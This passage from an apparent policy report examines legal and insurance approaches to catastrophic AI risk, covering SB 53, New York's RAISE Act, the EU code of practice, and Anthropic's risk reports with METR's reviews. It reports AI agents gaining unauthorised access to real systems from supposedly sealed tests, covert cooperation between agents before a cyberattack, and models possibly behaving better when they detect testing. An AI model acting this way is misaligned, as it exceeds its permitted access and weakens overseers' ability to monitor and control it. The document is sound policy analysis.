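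Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price, asked shallow questions about security and often reimbursed ransom payments, which is a warning for AI insurance. Trout's answer depends on a single pool, like the one for nuclear liability, and a regulator would then have to monitor the pool's prices.

The larger difficulty is the amount of cover. Trout suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would not make developers more careful. OpenAI reportedly has $300 million of cover, which is 0.15% of that. If the law required developers to buy anywhere near $200 billion of private insurance, they could not comply, and the requirement would amount to a ban.

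A pool of AI developers modeled on the nuclear one would also have trouble raising the money. The owners of 95 reactors can raise $15 billion by paying $158 million per reactor. Five AI developers would each have to pay $3 billion to reach the same total, or $40 billion to reach $200 billion. They might also have to pay just as a disaster was destroying the value of the whole industry. Reactor owners still have revenue after an accident at another plant, because people need electricity.

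### A federal backstop, prepared in advance

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered backstop but introduce it in stages. Insurers and developers would bear roughly the first $500 million in losses, a fund paid for by the industry would cover losses into the low tens of billions, and the federal government would cover losses beyond that. A federal agency would first collect reports of AI incidents to help Congress set these amounts.

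The law would have to define in advance which failures qualified, how large the total loss must be and who would certify it. CSIS points to the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, after which the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a $1.4 billion loss. A reactor accident is easy to identify because it happens at a known site, whereas a faulty AI model could affect thousands of businesses at once, and each might have used it differently.

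Waiting for incident data makes sense for failures that begin small. It helps much less with an unprecedented catastrophe, because records of deleted files and mistaken payments would not show how likely a permanent loss of control is. Price-Anderson suggests that Congress could set the amounts without knowing that probability, as long as it accepted that they were political choices.

CSIS says the backstop would never trigger and would cost nothing if the optimists are right. But a free guarantee can change behaviour before anyone claims on it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) objects that state-backed compensation for AI could keep profits private while the public bears the losses, and lead countries to compete by weakening their rules.

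Supporters reply that the public already bears those losses, because no government could credibly promise to leave disaster victims without help or to let a vital industry collapse. A formal backstop lets the government charge premiums and require safety measures beforehand. This is a good argument only when the government charges for the protection, which it does not do under the terrorism programme.

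### The state as insurer of last resort

A second proposal, from *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024), would have the government insure AI developers directly. Anyone training a model above a certain size would have to join and pay a fee for each training run, and the fee would be lower when experts think the system is safer. The fees that nuclear operators once paid for federal indemnity depended only on a reactor's power output, so an owner could not lower them by running the plant more carefully.

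The government would obtain the missing probability from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. To discourage lazy or dishonest answers, it would pay respondents using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

Suppose the survey asks whether a certain disaster has more than a 1% chance of happening. Respondents typically predict that 10% will say yes, but 30% do. Those who said yes score the logarithm of 30/10, or about 1.1, and those who said no score the logarithm of 70/90, or about −0.25. (A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.) People tend to think their own view is more common than others expect, so answering honestly usually gives them the best expected score if most other people are honest too.

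Developers would still want to understate the danger to keep their fees low. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own estimate when setting its fee, and having independent experts outnumber developers. The fees would help pay for safety research, and projects that several developers supported would receive larger public contributions.

The survey would give developers a clearer signal than the punitive damages that Weil proposes, because they would know the price before training a model instead of learning it from a jury. But rewarding experts for honest answers will not make their estimates accurate if they are all guessing.

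A government could borrow enough to compensate people for a $1 trillion disaster, but Trout concedes in a footnote that compensation would be impossible after human extinction because neither the government nor the victims would exist. Trout and colleagues also accept that no institution can insure against extinction, though they hope that insuring smaller disasters with related causes would reduce the danger.

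For extinction, the fee would be a tax on dangerous activity. A tax can make developers more careful even if nobody receives the money, but it has to be about the right size. The fee, like Weil's punitive awards, would depend on a guessed probability, and could be low enough for the largest developers to just pay it or high enough to stop nearly all training. Price-Anderson avoided this problem by charging for only as much harm as insurers were willing to cover, and left the rest to Congress.

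## AI laws that name loss of control: California, New York and the European Union

In 2025 California passed the first American law on catastrophic harm from the most capable AI models. The law lists a model escaping its developer's control among the dangers. New York later adopted the same wording, and the European Union names loss of control in a code of practice that most leading Western developers have signed. A company covered by these rules cannot easily claim that nobody had thought of such a harm, but within broad limits it still decides whether its models pose a serious risk of it.

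### The veto of SB 1047

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million of computing to train. A developer would have needed a way to shut such a model down completely, and could not have released it if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same act would be a crime when done by a human. The state's attorney general could have gone to court over an imminent threat before anyone was hurt.

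Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, complained that the bill focused on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored proven problems such as misinformation and discrimination. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for different reasons. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

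Newsom then convened a group of experts. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, they recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Newsom signed SB 53, which turned those recommendations into law, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 1047 as stricter than SB 53.

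### A "foreseeable and material risk"

The text of the act, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm. That means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

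- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- ends up "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

Under California's SB 53, an AI's evasion of control counts as a catastrophic risk only if it also threatens the act's minimum level of harm. An agent that is almost certain to escape and delete a few companies' records does not qualify, because the loss would be too small. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists evasion of control beside the minimum harm, as if either were enough.

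Once the possible harm exceeds the minimum, the developer's duties are the same for 51 deaths as for human extinction. The German constitutional court, by contrast, required the state to act at a lower probability when the possible harm was greater.

A California judge might read a similar scale into the word "material", since the act doesn't define "material" or "foreseeable". Suppose one model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 100 people and another has a 1 in 1 million chance of killing 8 billion. The expected losses are 0.1 and 8,000 deaths. Only the first risk might count if "material" means reasonably likely, but the second is far more material if the word refers to expected loss.

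### Developers write their own rules

A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what precautions it takes when a model reaches one, and how it manages the risk of a model getting around oversight inside the company. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models.

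SB 53 sets no maximum acceptable risk and does not require an official to approve a model. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final act only requires companies to describe their approach to using outside assessors. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A materially false statement about catastrophic risk is a violation unless the developer made it reasonably and in good faith.

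A company that must keep every promise it publishes has a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz (2026) describes a dispute over this involving Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, criticised the company for adding a weaker "frontier compliance framework" to its existing safety policy, because the framework contains nothing binding about models the company uses internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Both may be right. A company that does not yet know which precautions will work has good reason to avoid fixed commitments, but the public then has little to enforce.

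Incident reporting has gaps too. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Several failures in 2026 do not fit these categories well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup connected them to the internet. Nobody was injured, so these cases probably fell outside the reporting duty.

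The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face come closer, because they had cooperated covertly beforehand, according to *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Lawyers could still argue over whether the agents deceived OpenAI and whether that made a catastrophe materially more likely. SB 53 may not require developers to report near misses of this kind, even though they are the best evidence regulators could get about loss of control.

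The 15 days also start only when the developer finds the incident, so a developer that searches less thoroughly would have less to report. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed a case from January 2026, which it noticed in August while gathering records for the nonprofit evaluator METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

### New York copies California

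New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, the original bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that lawmakers amend it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the amendments replaced much of the text with California's. The amendments also removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

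Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that the two laws define catastrophic risk identically. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and creates an office within its financial regulator to oversee the law. That office may develop more expertise than an attorney general who deals with AI only occasionally, but it will have to apply the same undefined terms.

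### Systemic risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act regulates the most capable general-purpose models for "systemic risk". Article 3 defines this as a risk specific to such models that has a significant impact on the EU market because of their reach or their "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The act presumes that a model is capable enough to be covered if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's figure. The provider of a covered model must assess and mitigate the systemic risks, test the model and report serious incidents.

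The EU AI Act refers to loss of control in its preamble, as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", but not in its articles. Article 3 defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm. A strict reading of this definition could exclude any harm whose probability nobody can estimate.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, largely avoids both problems. Companies can sign it to show they comply with the act. Its safety chapter lists four risks that every signatory to that chapter must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". EU courts do not allow precautions against purely hypothetical risks,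 but a signatory cannot skip the assessment on that ground, because it has agreed to do it.

For each risk, a signatory describes how the harm might occur, tests the model and estimates the harm's probability and severity. The estimate may be qualitative, so a company can write that loss of control is "unlikely" and its impact "high" without giving a percentage. The company then compares the result with risk tiers it defined in advance, mainly by what a model can do. It must allow a safety margin and may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable.

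| Law | How it covers loss of control | Test | Minimum harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Model acts with little oversight and does what would be a crime | "Unreasonable risk" | Mass casualties or $500 million |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Model evades the control of its developer or user | "Foreseeable and material risk" | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion |
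| EU AI Act and code | People cannot reliably direct, change or shut down a model | "Reasonably foreseeable" effects, or wide reach | None in figures |

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the act. It must show in some other way that it complies with the act.

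The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to withdraw a model and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could owe €900 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but left the duty to assess systemic risk in place.

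The code also covers some incidents that SB 53 leaves out. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if nobody is hurt. This includes a breach in which the model copies its own weights to an outside computer.

### What is still left to the developer

The EU code now requires companies to assess the risk of loss of control whether or not they believe in the danger. California's law recognises loss of control as a kind of harm, but a developer can still deny that its own model poses a "foreseeable and material" risk of it.

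SB 53 may have more effect in court after a disaster than beforehand. A developer whose published framework describes how a model might circumvent oversight would struggle to convince a jury that nobody could have foreseen it. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly when it cited the nuclear regulator's own security planning against the agency. But the victims would still have to prove that the developer was careless, and a framework with sensible precautions would help the defence.

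Both systems let the developer define the thresholds for acceptable risk, run most of the tests and interpret the results. A developer could rate a risk "low", and neither text specifies how much evidence that rating requires.

### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

In its second risk report, in August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (models with aims their developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company thought the evidence might still support the earlier rating.

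Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on likelihoods expressed in words. It judges the models "unlikely" to have strong hidden capabilities. It says severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour without anyone noticing is "very unlikely", based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way Anthropic trained these models, and tests of the finished models. If such misalignment did exist, the report considers it "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

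Each of the four reasons alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on how independent they are. Suppose someone starts by thinking misalignment is as likely as not, and each reason divides the odds by four. If the reasons are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 256, a probability of about 0.4%. If one mistake undermines them all, so that together they count as only one reason, the probability is 20%. The reasons could share such a mistake if models behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that this may happen more often than it believes.

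In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on trust in Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied.

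The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it removed nothing. But in May, METR (2026) had raised a similar objection to another part of the previous report, the part on AI systems that automate research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

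METR thus accepted Anthropic's conclusion while rejecting much of the argument for it. Under SB 53, METR's objections would not have stopped Anthropic from releasing a model, because the company has to publish its assessment and follow its own framework but does not have to convince an outsider. European officials can challenge a weak assessment, though the code does not specify how confident a company must be before it calls a risk acceptable.

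### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold lets a regulator act without knowing how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose a developer worries that a model could copy itself to an outside server and keep running there. The developer chooses ten tasks that such an escape would require and decides that any model that completes at least five must stay on isolated computers. If the next model completes six, the precaution applies, regardless of how likely anyone thinks the model is to try to escape.

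Setting the threshold at five tasks instead of two or nine still requires a judgement about danger, but people can make that judgement in advance and debate it in public. The 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ figures in the AI laws are cruder thresholds of the same type. A company can calculate whether a model will cross them before training starts, but they measure computing power, which is a poor guide to what the finished model can do.

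It may also be unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already passed the company's early warning threshold. By then the models had reached the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests, so the scores could no longer distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one.

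Outsiders may be unable to check the answer. Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. SB 53 also permits redactions for trade secrets. Such redactions are reasonable protection for a company, but the public often has to take the evaluator's word as a result.

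### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The operator must make the argument, and a regulator can refuse permission if it is unconvincing. Britain made offshore oil companies prepare safety cases after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, sorts the possible arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. METR's review relied mostly on the first argument and doubted Anthropic's evidence for the second and third. The first argument weakens as models become more capable, and Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace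 the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer.

A safety case requires the developer to prove that a model is safe, so a risk that cannot be tested can block the release. If officials instead have to prove that the model is dangerous before they can stop it, the same lack of evidence favours the developer. METR's findings would probably have been enough for Anthropic if officials had the burden of proof, but not if Anthropic had it and the regulator wanted confidence instead of a best guess.

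The regulator still has to decide what "acceptably safe" means. If it demanded certainty, it would ban everything, a result the German judges wanted to avoid in the collider case. Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. A British Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found the safety case full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway. A developer that has spent billions of dollars on a model will be tempted to make the same assumption.

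### Bans triggered by listed traits

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter rule in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress has not passed, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with "precursor" traits listed in the bill. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

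Under such a ban, nobody would have to estimate the danger of a particular model, because Congress would already have decided that systems with those traits are too dangerous to build. The bill depends heavily on its list of traits. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI systems people already use. The traits, like the danger signs on Robin Hanson's list, may be matters of degree.

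Mistakenly banning a safe model would also do much more harm than mistakenly putting it over a threshold that triggers extra testing. Wrongly classifying a safe model under SB 53 produces some unnecessary paperwork, while a ban would deprive the public of everything the model could have done for them. Supporters of a ban can answer that failing to ban a dangerous model might be irreversible, which brings back the argument over maximin. Casar has since made a narrower ban a priority for the next Congress. It would cover only recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

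### Amodei's outline

In June 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei 2026) described measures such as transparency laws as "not enough". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) proposed stronger measures through federal legislation, which would cover risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators embedded inside companies, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and the overall pace of frontier AI. Under this proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

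Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can change the chance by how they build it. On this view, a law should regulate conduct, and a waiting period does this without anyone having to estimate a probability. But someone still has to choose its length, and 60 days helps only if people can find a problem in that time. An evaluator who cannot tell at the start whether a model is hiding something may still be unable to tell at the end.

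Amodei opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic voluntarily delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, which suggests a delay at one company achieves little unless its competitors also wait.

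### Do these rules protect large companies?

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to suit itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had criticised Amodei's September essay on other grounds. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and that regulation can help, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

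The charge does not fit the state laws very well. Their main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so Anthropic has to write a safety framework and a small competitor does not. California's legislators said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, and admitted those companies' models might need regulating later. A start-up that grew past the limit would face new costs, but they would be small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

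A speed limit could protect the leading companies more. Rivals can catch up if only the leader has to wait 90 days, but if everyone has to wait, whoever is ahead when the law passes keeps the advantage for longer. Independent evaluators and a regulator that does not rely on the companies' own tests would reduce that problem but not remove it.

A draft bill that Anthropic gave to Congress makes the suspicion more reasonable. Mowshowitz, who covered the leaked text, thought it was stronger than a rival federal bill in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Calvin objected that the draft also seemed to set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft better, but argued that the company had accepted costly restrictions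 elsewhere and had supported a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

Since Newsom vetoed SB 1047, AI agents have broken into real companies' systems from supposedly sealed tests, which weakens critics' argument that loss of control is speculative. These incidents are enough to justify modest measures such as reporting, outside testing and a working shutdown, though they do not show that a permanent loss of control is likely.
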